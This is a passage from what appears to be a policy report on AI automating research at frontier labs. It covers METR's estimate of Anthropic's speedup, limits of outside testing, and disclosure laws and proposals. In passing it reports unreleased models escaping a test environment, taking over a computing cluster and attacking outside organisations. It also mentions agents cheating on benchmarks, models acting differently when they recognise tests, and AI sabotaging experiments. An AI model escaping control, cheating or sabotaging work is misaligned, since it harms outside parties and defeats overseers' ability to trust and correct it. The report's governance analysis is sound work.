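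The result depends mostly on the squaring. If labour counted for 35% of the mix, the top of the range in Kwa's simpler model, the same 2- to 3-fold acceleration would require researchers to work 7 to 23 times faster. If chips were a strict limit, no speedup of researchers would be enough. METR's conclusion that AI caused most of the acceleration is therefore some evidence that chips were not a strict limit at Anthropic in 2026.

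The assumption that AI helps only by making people faster matters almost as much. Agents could also help by picking better experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn measured a 2.3-fold saving in computing power on experiment design. If that saving applied across the company, the staff speedup needed to double progress would fall from 4–9 times to about 2–4 times.

The result is also at least as uncertain as METR's estimate. If methods normally supply half of progress and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, researchers would need to be about twice as fast for overall progress to reach 1.3 times its old pace, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. For progress to reach 3 times its old pace, they would need to be almost 18 times as fast.

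The match with the figure of 12 times that staff reported in the Slack polls is weak support, because staff in METR's earlier studies tended to overstate how much AI sped them up and the calculation could easily have come out at 4 or 20. The direction is more certain than the size, because the gain to researchers must exceed the gain in progress as long as chips and training runs also contribute to progress.

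Cotra called the METR report the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years, and argued that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes the next doubling will be as easy as the last, and the bottleneck analysis that might help test this assumption is redacted.

### How Anthropic's account changed between February and November

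METR had been reviewing Anthropic's statements about acceleration since the spring. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from models automating R&D was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had overlooked acceleration before full automation, relied on a small staff survey, and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but other evidence persuaded it, including its own tests of the model.

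By the August risk report, the question had moved from whether AI could replace researchers to whether it had doubled the rate of progress. The published version described a large speedup in Anthropic's research, but less than a doubling. METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2x.

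METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic had told the public that acceleration was below two, but neither it nor METR had measurements precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Three months later, METR's own interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8.

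METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November with the main assessment, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold at the time.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. The speedup estimates in the company's system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks, rose as more data came in. Mowshowitz cites a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the late-September card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the card for a Haiku model.

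On 2 November, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it filed an amended prospectus with the US securities regulator that said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, a Chinese news report on the filing, adds that the company had not judged any current model to be over the threshold and was still assessing the data. Anthropic also wrote that it had no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible.

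A week later, Anthropic made two statements that seemed to contradict each other. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a second amendment to the prospectus, filed on 10 November, it said the company had met the threshold. Zinner reconciles the two by noting that the system card concerned one model, while the filing concerned the company's overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Anthropic said explicitly that it was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

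Counting expected progress made a practical difference, because if only observed progress had counted, Anthropic might still have been arguing in mid-November about whether its models were above or below 2. Even with expected progress counted, 10 November came 118 days after 15 July, when METR thought the threshold had plausibly already been crossed. A company moving at twice the old pace makes nearly eight months of normal progress in that time.

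### What a coding trigger would have caught

If Anthropic had been required to report a superhuman coder, it would probably have had nothing to report during this period. No public evidence suggests that it had enough agents working 30 times as fast as its best engineer at every kind of coding to meet the definition. It had not reached the automated coder milestone either, since it still relied on its engineers to direct and review the work. Yet METR judged that AI was already causing most of a doubling in the pace of progress.

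AI's research judgement had not caught up either. Progress sped up while people still led most of the research and AI was not yet making major contributions on its own to the core of model training. Officials who expected AI to master coding, then research judgement, and only then speed up progress would have been watching for the wrong sign.

Faster coding may still have caused the speedup. The researcher who could now try ideas that once took a day or two to implement was describing how faster coding leads to more experiments, and the argument for a coding trigger depends on that mechanism. A lower coding threshold could have caught the change if this was the main cause, but no coding test would have caught it if the main cause was hiring, better use of chips or better choice of experiments. METR's public report does not divide the speedup among these causes, though the unpublished evidence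 might.

Officials could have learned a good deal from facts Anthropic already had. METR reached its conclusion from benchmark scores, staffing figures and the dates models became available inside the company, without testing the unreleased models. A small team needed eleven weeks and the company's consent to compile this information.

All of this depends on one estimate for one company. If progress is only 1.1 times as fast as before, the bottom of METR's range, governments would have missed little acceleration by waiting for a superhuman coder. METR's team thought a figure that low was unlikely, though not all of its members agreed that progress had doubled in speed. The evidence that might persuade a sceptic is in the part Anthropic removed.

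## Can outside testers see what a company's own coding agents can do?

Outside testers mostly work with the models that companies sell. They put a model in their own scaffold, cap the tokens it may use, and give it tasks they wrote themselves. Staff at the company may have a newer model, a scaffold tuned to it, and much more computing power for each job. Their agents can also read the company's code, and the staff have had months of practice directing them.

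Any of these differences can make an agent look weaker in an outside test than it is inside the company. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, and the elicitation gap is how far a test result falls short of that. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists carefully written prompts and access to tools among the many ways to improve a model after training.

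### How far ahead the internal model is

In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that a company's internal models were 1.2 months ahead of its public ones, with an 80% range from about a week to six months. Two older cases fall outside that range. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck notes that OpenAI finished the main training run for GPT-4 about seven months before release and kept its reasoning model o1 secret for ten months. OpenAI spent some of those seven months on further training and testing, so staff did not have the finished GPT-4 for the whole period.

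A more recent lead was shorter, at least at first. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. The lead continued after the announcement because Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations. On Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks, the April 2026 version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. An early internal version of Mythos Preview was much weaker than the April one, so a tester with early access could still have underestimated what staff were using later.

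Buck estimates that working inside an AI company is generally worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and the staff Buck asked gave similar answers. But this covers everything safety-relevant that an insider learns. Buck thinks early knowledge of what models can do is a small part of it, since competition now pushes companies to release models quickly. Buck expects insiders' lead to shrink further at first but, like Toner and colleagues, expects it to grow once AI speeds up a company's own research.

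A lead of a given length also matters more when progress is faster. The table shows how much longer an internal model's time horizon would be than a public model's if both were on the same trend.

| Lead | Where the figure comes from | Horizon doubles every 7 months | Horizon doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 months | 2025 forecast, median | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| 2.5 months | Buck's estimate | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
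| 6 months | 2025 forecast, top of range | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 10 months | o1 | 2.7 times | 6.9 times |

If a public model had a 40-hour horizon and the company's internal model were 2.5 months ahead, the internal model's horizon would be about 65 hours at the late-2026 pace. Testing delays widen the gap. METR warns that it may take some time to measure a new public model and may skip some releases.

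### Changing the scaffold

AI companies have put a lot of work into their coding products, so METR's plain scaffolds might be limiting the models' performance. METR (2026) tested this in February by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in a simple loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. It also ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in a METR scaffold that generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the one rated highest.

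Neither product was clearly better than the scaffold METR compared it with. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat the simple loop in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat METR's scaffold in 14.5%. One likely reason is that companies design these products for a person who checks in now and then. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering more help, though no user was present. METR could test only publicly available products, so its result does not cover scaffolds that companies keep internal.

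Scaffolds made a larger difference on general office-style tasks, such as searching the web and reading files. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each question. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst. That gap excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points. GPT-5.5's gap was only 6 points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but Opus gained more from structured scaffolds on the harder questions than the weaker Claude models did. One scaffold had different tools from the other two, which may account for part of the gaps.

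Starace cites earlier work in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. Together with METR's result, this suggests that testers who use a poor scaffold can miss about half of a model's ability, while those who use a competent general one may miss very little.

The scaffold can also change the cost of the work. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared 18 models in several scaffolds and found that, in the strongest cases, a specialised scaffold matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that this is roughly the saving that two years of ordinary price falls would bring, but warn that some specialised scaffolds may suit only the benchmark they were built for. A hundredfold saving could decide whether a company has a superhuman coder, because agents that would need five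 times its entire computing budget in the worse scaffold would need only 5% of it in the better one.

A company can also train a model inside the scaffold its staff will use, then adjust the scaffold to suit the model. Gundlach and colleagues suspect this gives the company an advantage outsiders cannot copy, but they could not tell from their data whether it already does.

### Raising the token budget

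Testers have to stop a run at some point, usually after a fixed number of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on two software benchmarks by about 25%. Beyond that range the gains were small. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), also written mostly by AISI staff, reports that going from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro. METR similarly found that quadrupling Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon.

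The result was very different on cybersecurity tasks. When AISI raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million, the best models' time horizon at an 80% success rate rose from about 2 hours to about 14. Newer models gained more than older ones, so progress also looked about 60% faster at the higher limit. At that ratio, a tester who measured a doubling time of five months with a low limit would have measured about three months with a high one.

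Task length may explain much of the difference. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs, from thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are short enough that 16 million tokens is plenty, but the same limit would make month-long projects look impossible.

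Long tests quickly become expensive. If a billion tokens cost $1,000, giving an agent six attempts at each of 30 week-long tasks, with a billion tokens per attempt, would cost $180,000 for one model in one scaffold. AI companies have given METR free tokens, which covers the cost but lets the company being tested partly determine the size of the test.

A company can also run many attempts and keep the best. If an agent succeeds once in five tries, ten independent attempts give it an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. This helps only if someone can tell which attempt worked. McFadyen and colleagues also found that splitting a fixed budget among several short attempts helped least on tasks such as coding, where the agent builds on its earlier steps.

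### The company's code and staff

There is much less experimental evidence on the value of the company's code and of experience using its agents. An agent that can search years of internal code, experiment logs and bug reports may have some of the advantage that maintainers had over METR's contractors. An outside test made of self-contained tasks deliberately removes this advantage so that people and agents start on equal terms.

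Staff also learn which jobs an agent can finish alone, how to divide up the rest and when to step in. This may be why the gains kept growing in the study of 802 developers. If the trigger concerns an agent that can replace engineers, a test should exclude the engineers' skill at directing it. If the trigger concerns how much faster the company works, excluding that skill would make the measured speedup too small.

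### When an outside test flatters the agent

Benchmarks can also overstate how well agents do company work, which is seldom as tidy as benchmark tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that some apparent successes on long tasks were cheating. A tester who looked only at the scores would have counted them as successes.

Generous scoring rules have a similar effect. McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit up to 999 answers in a run and counted the run as a success if any was right. This raised scores by 14.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 10.4 on TerminalBench, another test of software work, compared with counting only the first answer. The method is a fair way to find the limit of a model's ability, but a researcher who asks an agent for a new data pipeline has no grader to pick out the one good version.

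Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast suggests that the gap between benchmarks and company work may mislead outside testers more than the lead of internal models over public ones. Their guesses for three parts of that gap (large codebases, missing feedback and specialised knowledge) add up to about 11 months of progress for Lifland and 6 for Jurkovic, while FutureSearch's add up to 32. Those are months at the 2024 pace, but even at twice that pace the smallest total would be about 3 months, more than double the 1.2 months they allowed for the internal lead. The short horizons that OpenAI and Google reported on their internal tasks fit this pattern. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that most benchmarks cover software engineering and leave out the choice of research ideas.

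The two errors affect different kinds of work, so they do not cancel out. Outsiders could underestimate a company's agents on long tasks with clear goals, because a small token budget hides what the agents could do, and overestimate them on tasks with vague goals, because tidy benchmarks exaggerate their ability. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and OpenAI accepts that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use.

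### What a tester would need

To measure a company's agents, a tester would need the model that staff currently use, with the same scaffold and helper agents. The tester should also be able to spend as much on a task as the company would. AISI recommends testing at several budgets and reporting the score at each one, because a score that is still rising at the largest budget is only a lower bound. Some tasks would have to come from the company's own code, or the test would repeat the errors of the public benchmarks.

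Step-by-step logs of what an agent did help testers see when a test has understated or overstated the agent's abilities. AISI staff went through 6,390 transcripts of AISI's tests and found refusals and faulty tools, either of which can make a model look less able than it is. Logs can also expose cheating, which can make a model look more able than it is. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) sets out a method for reading logs. It is by Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, a group that includes staff from AISI, METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

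A tester also needs to be free to publish. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards from judgements whose basis is hidden. Methods for measuring these risks are immature, so other researchers need to see the evidence to find mistakes. Cotra's main concern is testing whether a model would resist human control. Coding tests are easier to standardise, but the argument still applies to them when the tester has to choose the tasks and the comparison group.

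### What companies object to

Companies have reasons to refuse some of this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors, and that details of the company's computing power and training are commercially sensitive. Anthropic's answer is to show the evidence to outside evaluators, who then publish reasoned conclusions. That protects the secrets, but readers have to trust the evaluator, as they did with METR's redacted report. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could give sensitive figures only to auditors or a few government officials.

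Giving outsiders access to an unreleased model gives thieves more targets. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that no sensitive information leaked, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. A company could reduce this risk by having testers work on its own machines, so that the model never leaves them.

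### The access testers have now

Outside testers' access has grown quickly but remains mostly voluntary. In November 2025 METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before release under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. METR got better terms in a pilot with four companies in February and March 2026. It could read the internal models' unedited reasoning, and the companies saw a draft of the final report a week before publication but could not veto it.

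The pilot still gave companies a lot of control, since any of them could have left without the public knowing and each could redact its own non-public information. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies. Since METR ran no unreleased models in its autumn study of Anthropic, neither study combined full records with a test of the agents on the company's own code.

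Anthropic's October announcement could give outside testers a better view of what its coding agents can do. The company has begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also uses the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. It says independent evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially.

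Among government institutes, the UK's AISI has had some of the best-documented access. Anthropic gave it two versions of Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, and McFadyen and colleagues note that the newer version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. But they used Mythos Preview only for the cyber tests. Their published software results cover older models that companies had already released, the newest of them from March 2026.

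## What must companies already tell governments, and what has been proposed?

Outside testers see what companies agree to show them, whereas governments can demand information by law. By late 2026, three American states and the European Union had passed laws covering the most capable models, while the US federal government still relied on companies to share information voluntarily. None of these rules requires a company to report that AI is automating its R&D, although some cover models that a company uses only internally.

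### Duties already in law

| Rule | Who reports | What, and when | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 calculations | Summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months; critical safety incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same companies | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours, from January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
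| EU AI Act | Developers that put general-purpose models on the EU market | Notice within two weeks once a model's training passes 10^25 calculations; serious incidents | European Commission |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Developers that volunteer | Access to models above a classified threshold for cyber ability, up to 30 days before release to selected partners | Federal agencies |

California's law covers companies' internal use of AI models more closely than the other laws do. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, an online legal database, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of a model. The state must provide a confidential channel for these summaries, and anyone reporting a safety incident must say whether it involved internal use.

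But "catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning. The definition on Counsel Stack covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Faster research does not directly cause either. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, yet thought it plausible that the same models had already passed the company's threshold for acceleration. A company in that position could send California an accurate summary without mentioning the acceleration. Three months between summaries is also a long gap, because a company progressing at twice the old pace makes six months of normal progress in that time.

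The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the law with a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. That bill would have given companies 72 hours to report an incident and set fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation, or $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The RAISE Act exempts universities engaged in research and applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in New York. Illinois followed in 2026 with a law that KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) describes as the first to require third-party audits. The American Enterprise Institute's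 *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws.

The California and New York laws both require companies to publish safety frameworks that apply to internal models, but neither requires any disclosure specific to automated R&D, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute gives the example of July 2026, when unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside organisations. In its view, neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. Under California's whistleblower protections, an employee who reasonably believes that automated R&D poses a catastrophic danger can still report it.

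The EU notice is the only mandatory one in the table triggered by a technical measurement, the amount of computing used in training. That amount doesn't show whether people or agents did the engineering. If two companies trained equally large models, one with 500 engineers and the other with agents doing most of the work, their notices would look the same. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, lists the ability to automate AI R&D among the capabilities that can make a model risky, but it has no separate notice for that ability. Toner and colleagues add that the Act may not cover internal use at all if a company runs the model outside the EU, as American companies can.

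In 2023 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry, to make companies report on their largest training runs. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order that required these reports. Toner and colleagues note that the government could use the same Act to require private disclosures about AI R&D, so a future notification requirement might not need a new law.

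### The executive order of June 2026

The nearest existing model of a capability trigger is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Its trigger is skill at cyber operations, and the process has four steps:

1. Federal agencies build a classified set of tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
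2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development reaches that level.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences first.

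SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reported that an earlier draft called for access up to 90 days before release. The final order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

A secret test has a clear advantage for any capability trigger because companies cannot train a model on questions they have never seen. Training on test questions was one of the problems that made SWE-bench Verified unreliable. An agency could in principle build a classified set of engineering tasks in the same way.

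The timing would work badly for coding agents, though. The 30 days count back from the day a model first leaves the company, which makes sense for cyber attacks because much of the danger comes from outsiders who get hold of the model. But a coding agent starts speeding up AI R&D on the first day that staff use it. If a company used such an agent for six months before sharing it, officials would get access in the sixth month at the earliest. If the company never shared it, the order would set no date for access.

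The public cannot judge how well the arrangement works. The agencies met their 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Later that month the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

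Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the records and sued. The government then released 132 pages, which the AI critic Gary Marcus thought revealed very little (Marcus, 2026, in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It suggests that government-funded research centres, which take no money from AI developers, should assess the tests while the agencies keep the final decision.

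### Two bills and a Senate draft

The closest legal text to a notice about self-acceleration is the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models it covers. Developers would have to report certain events within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that they had occurred. One such event is evidence that a covered model "when unprompted" has shown the ability to materially accelerate or automate the research, engineering or improvement of advanced AI systems, if the developer also believes that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety.

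An engineer who asks Claude to make a training program run faster has prompted it, so if "unprompted" is read literally, the bill might cover only agents that take up such work by themselves. That would leave out nearly everything that agents did at Anthropic in 2026. On a looser reading, the word excludes only abilities that testers draw out with special instructions, and ordinary coding agents count. The bill also doesn't define "materially", so a company that thought its research was going 20% faster would have to guess whether to report.

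On the looser reading, Anthropic might have had to notify the Commerce Department about three months before it told investors that it had met its own threshold. In August 2026 the company privately estimated that AI R&D was going almost twice as fast as before. If it had accepted that this had serious implications for security, the notice would have been due within a week.

Under Moran's bill, the department would have to inform congressional leaders and several committee chairs of a report within 30 days, or within 48 hours if the report described an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The report would be exempt from public records requests. Governments could use it to respond to a security risk, but not to regulate the company or bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. Failing to report could cost a company up to $2 million a day.

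The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is broader and less focused on AI R&D. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Large developers would have to publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they decide whether to use a model internally. They would also have to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These incidents include events such as the theft of a model or the loss of control over one, but not a model becoming good at AI R&D.

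To count as a large developer under the bill, a company must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. A company that raised $5 billion from investors, spent it all on automating research and sold nothing would not qualify, although it would have a strong reason to keep its best agents to itself. The Commerce Department could raise the computing and spending thresholds but could not lower them. Yet self-acceleration would produce better methods faster than anything else, and better methods let companies build strong models with less computing.

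The sponsors want one national standard instead of a patchwork of state laws (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). A draft under negotiation in the Senate would go further, according to Stan (2026). It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The state duties in the table could therefore disappear before anyone has learned much from them.

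### Regular figures

Several groups would rather have companies report numbers on a schedule than wait for one event. The most detailed plan is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. It borrows from the rules for publicly traded US companies, which file a report every quarter and a separate one soon after any major event. AI developers would do the same for the automation of their R&D, with four business days to report a material change.

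The filings would be based on figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that agents use when working autonomously and the share of their output that a person examined. Companies' own estimates, such as the number of researcher hours that agents replace, would only supplement these figures. In each filing, the company would also report whether people still had the time and information to check the agents' work. The filings would be confidential, but the government would publish an annual report on the combined data.

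The blueprint would close the gap in the FRONTIER Act by covering any company that trains a model with at least 10^26 calculations and spends $100 million a year on training, whether or not it sells anything. It would also require each developer's safety framework to cover automated AI R&D, set thresholds for action, and state when the company will notify the government. A company could choose a coding milestone as one of those thresholds, but the blueprint doesn't suggest one.

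The Institute for Progress wants companies to disclose much of the same information, but voluntarily. The first of its 23 recommendations asks them to publish figures including how far their internal models are ahead of public ones, how often people review agents' work, and how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed. The institute would legally require only risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection and documents that describe how a model should behave.

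Either disclosure regime might help because a company's data can differ from public data. The institute notes that Anthropic's own benchmarks put its Mythos models on a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks had shown no recent speedup as of August 2026. An official who could see only the public figures would have had little reason to worry.

The two groups disagree about why companies don't disclose more. The Institute for Progress thinks commercial worries are manageable and companies could return to publishing as they did a few years ago. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks companies have a reason to keep this evidence private, so disclosure has to be mandatory and uniform. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report fit the second view better, although a confidential filing would have removed the main reason for the redactions.

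### Choosing what to measure

Toner and colleagues sorted possible indicators by how easy they would be to collect and how valuable they would be. Only three came out as both especially easy and especially valuable:

- the length of task that AI can complete
- the speed at which training methods are improving
- the impressions of AI researchers themselves

Participants in the 2025 workshop considered software engineering benchmarks easy to collect but not especially valuable, so they evidently doubted that officials could learn much from coding scores alone. Toner and colleagues suggest that companies give detailed figures to the government and more general ones to the public.

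*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al.) proposes 14 metrics and identifies four as promising for confidential reports to governments. Companies could also combine their figures into industry-wide totals, so that no single company's stood out.

| Metric | What an official could learn |
|---|---|
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a large training run | Whether people still choose the company's direction |
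| Incidents in which AI tried to subvert R&D work, for example by sabotaging an experiment | Whether the company's oversight has to grow |
| How the company divides its computing power among R&D activities | Whether agents are taking over work, since they need chips to run |
| Computing as a share of all spending on AI R&D | Whether chips are replacing staff |

The last metric is simple to calculate. A company that spends $3 billion on computing and $1 billion on staff and other R&D costs has a computing share of 75%. If it doubles its computing and hires nobody, the share rises to about 86%. The share would also rise if chips became more expensive or the company started larger training runs, so officials would need to read it alongside the other figures. Chan and colleagues stress that the metrics work best together. If agents took part in more major decisions while more of their work proved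 defective, that would be a much worse sign than either change alone.

All four concern what the company has handed over to its agents rather than how well the agents code, so they could have revealed the change at a company like Anthropic, whose engineers remained indispensable. But they would tend to lag behind the agents' abilities, because a company changes its budgets and procedures only after it finds that the agents can do the work.

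Collecting figures is useful only if somebody in government can interpret them. The Institute for Progress recommends at least $84 million a year and a staff of 184 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, which could then place people inside AI companies. The institute also recommends that the body write guidelines in advance, including risk thresholds for automated AI R&D and the response to each, so that staff who receive a notice have a plan to follow.

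### Calls to control the pace

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter is based on three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI R&D, that this would pose serious risks, and that having the option to pace it is a good way to reduce those risks. According to the institute's report, the letter does not justify these claims in detail.

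The institute found support for the first claim and treated the other two as plausible but hard to measure. It also proposed a narrower meaning for "pacing". If a company's automated R&D passed a risk threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from that work to safety research, defences or products based on existing models. Progress could still be faster than it is today. This would require some form of notice, because the government would need to know when a company passed the threshold.

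Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more demanding plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Leading companies would have to assess their models' risks, allow outside testing and host evaluators inside their labs. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

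Under this plan, officials would learn about a powerful coding agent before it began the work that worries them, when the June order requires nothing. The wait would be a drawback, because at the late-2026 pace agents' time horizons would nearly double in 90 days. Someone would also have to decide what counts as "much stronger", and the company would have good reason to argue that its new model was only slightly better.

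### Where the proposals stand on coding

None of these laws, bills or plans names a coding milestone. Moran's bill comes closest in wording, because it lists engineering among the activities that AI might automate, ties the duty to an event and sets a deadline. The material-change filing proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation might come closer in practice, because it would apply when agents took over a large part of a company's R&D, even if no one had shown that they matched the best engineer. Clymer and colleagues mention software engineers in their Threshold One, but do not tie it to notifying a government.

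These proposals omit a superhuman coding trigger because most of them try to track automation of the whole R&D process, and coding is only one part of it.

### Objections and replies

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to serve itself. Complying with rules that require lawyers, auditors and government approval takes a much smaller share of a large company's budget than of a newcomer's, and a power to block training could hold back a rival that was about to catch up. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal law, so the companies are trying to shape the rules.

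Supporters can reply that these duties would fall on only a handful of companies. The Institute for Progress set a condition that its proposals should not create an apparatus that concentrates power in a few companies or puts cautious ones at a disadvantage. It also records public support for managing the pace of AI development from leaders of competing companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI. Rivals who agree to slow down together may be acting responsibly or may be protecting their position. The charge that such rules protect established companies applies more strongly to a power to block training than to a notice requirement, which leaves a newcomer free to continue.

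Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan doubt the value of a warning for a different reason. If people and organisations adapt slowly, a sudden advance inside one company need not change the outside world quickly, and a warning about it may matter less than preparing society for AI in general. They call resilience the most neglected defence. Supporters of a notice would answer that an early warning gives slow institutions the extra time they need. The two sides' positions are compatible on much of the policy. The institute's recommendations include spending on cyber and biological defences, and it looked for measures worth having even if automated R&D proved less dangerous than feared. The two sides disagree about urgency, because if slow adaptation limits how quickly AI changes the world, a delay of a few months in the notice would do little harm.

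Others fear what a government would do with the information. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports that Protect Democracy sued over concerns that the secret testing arrangement could hide manipulation and corruption. Americans for Responsible Innovation states that the administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria, despite the order's language against licensing. The blueprint gives no examples, so the scale is hard to judge. But a voluntary scheme can work like a licence if companies fear the consequences of refusing, and a coding notice could develop in the same way.

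The group would respond by writing limits into law. Only named senior officials could order a company to stop, and the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. No company would face a penalty merely for reporting truthfully, and the scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Moran's bill instead relies on Congress, requiring the department to tell leaders of both parties about each report.

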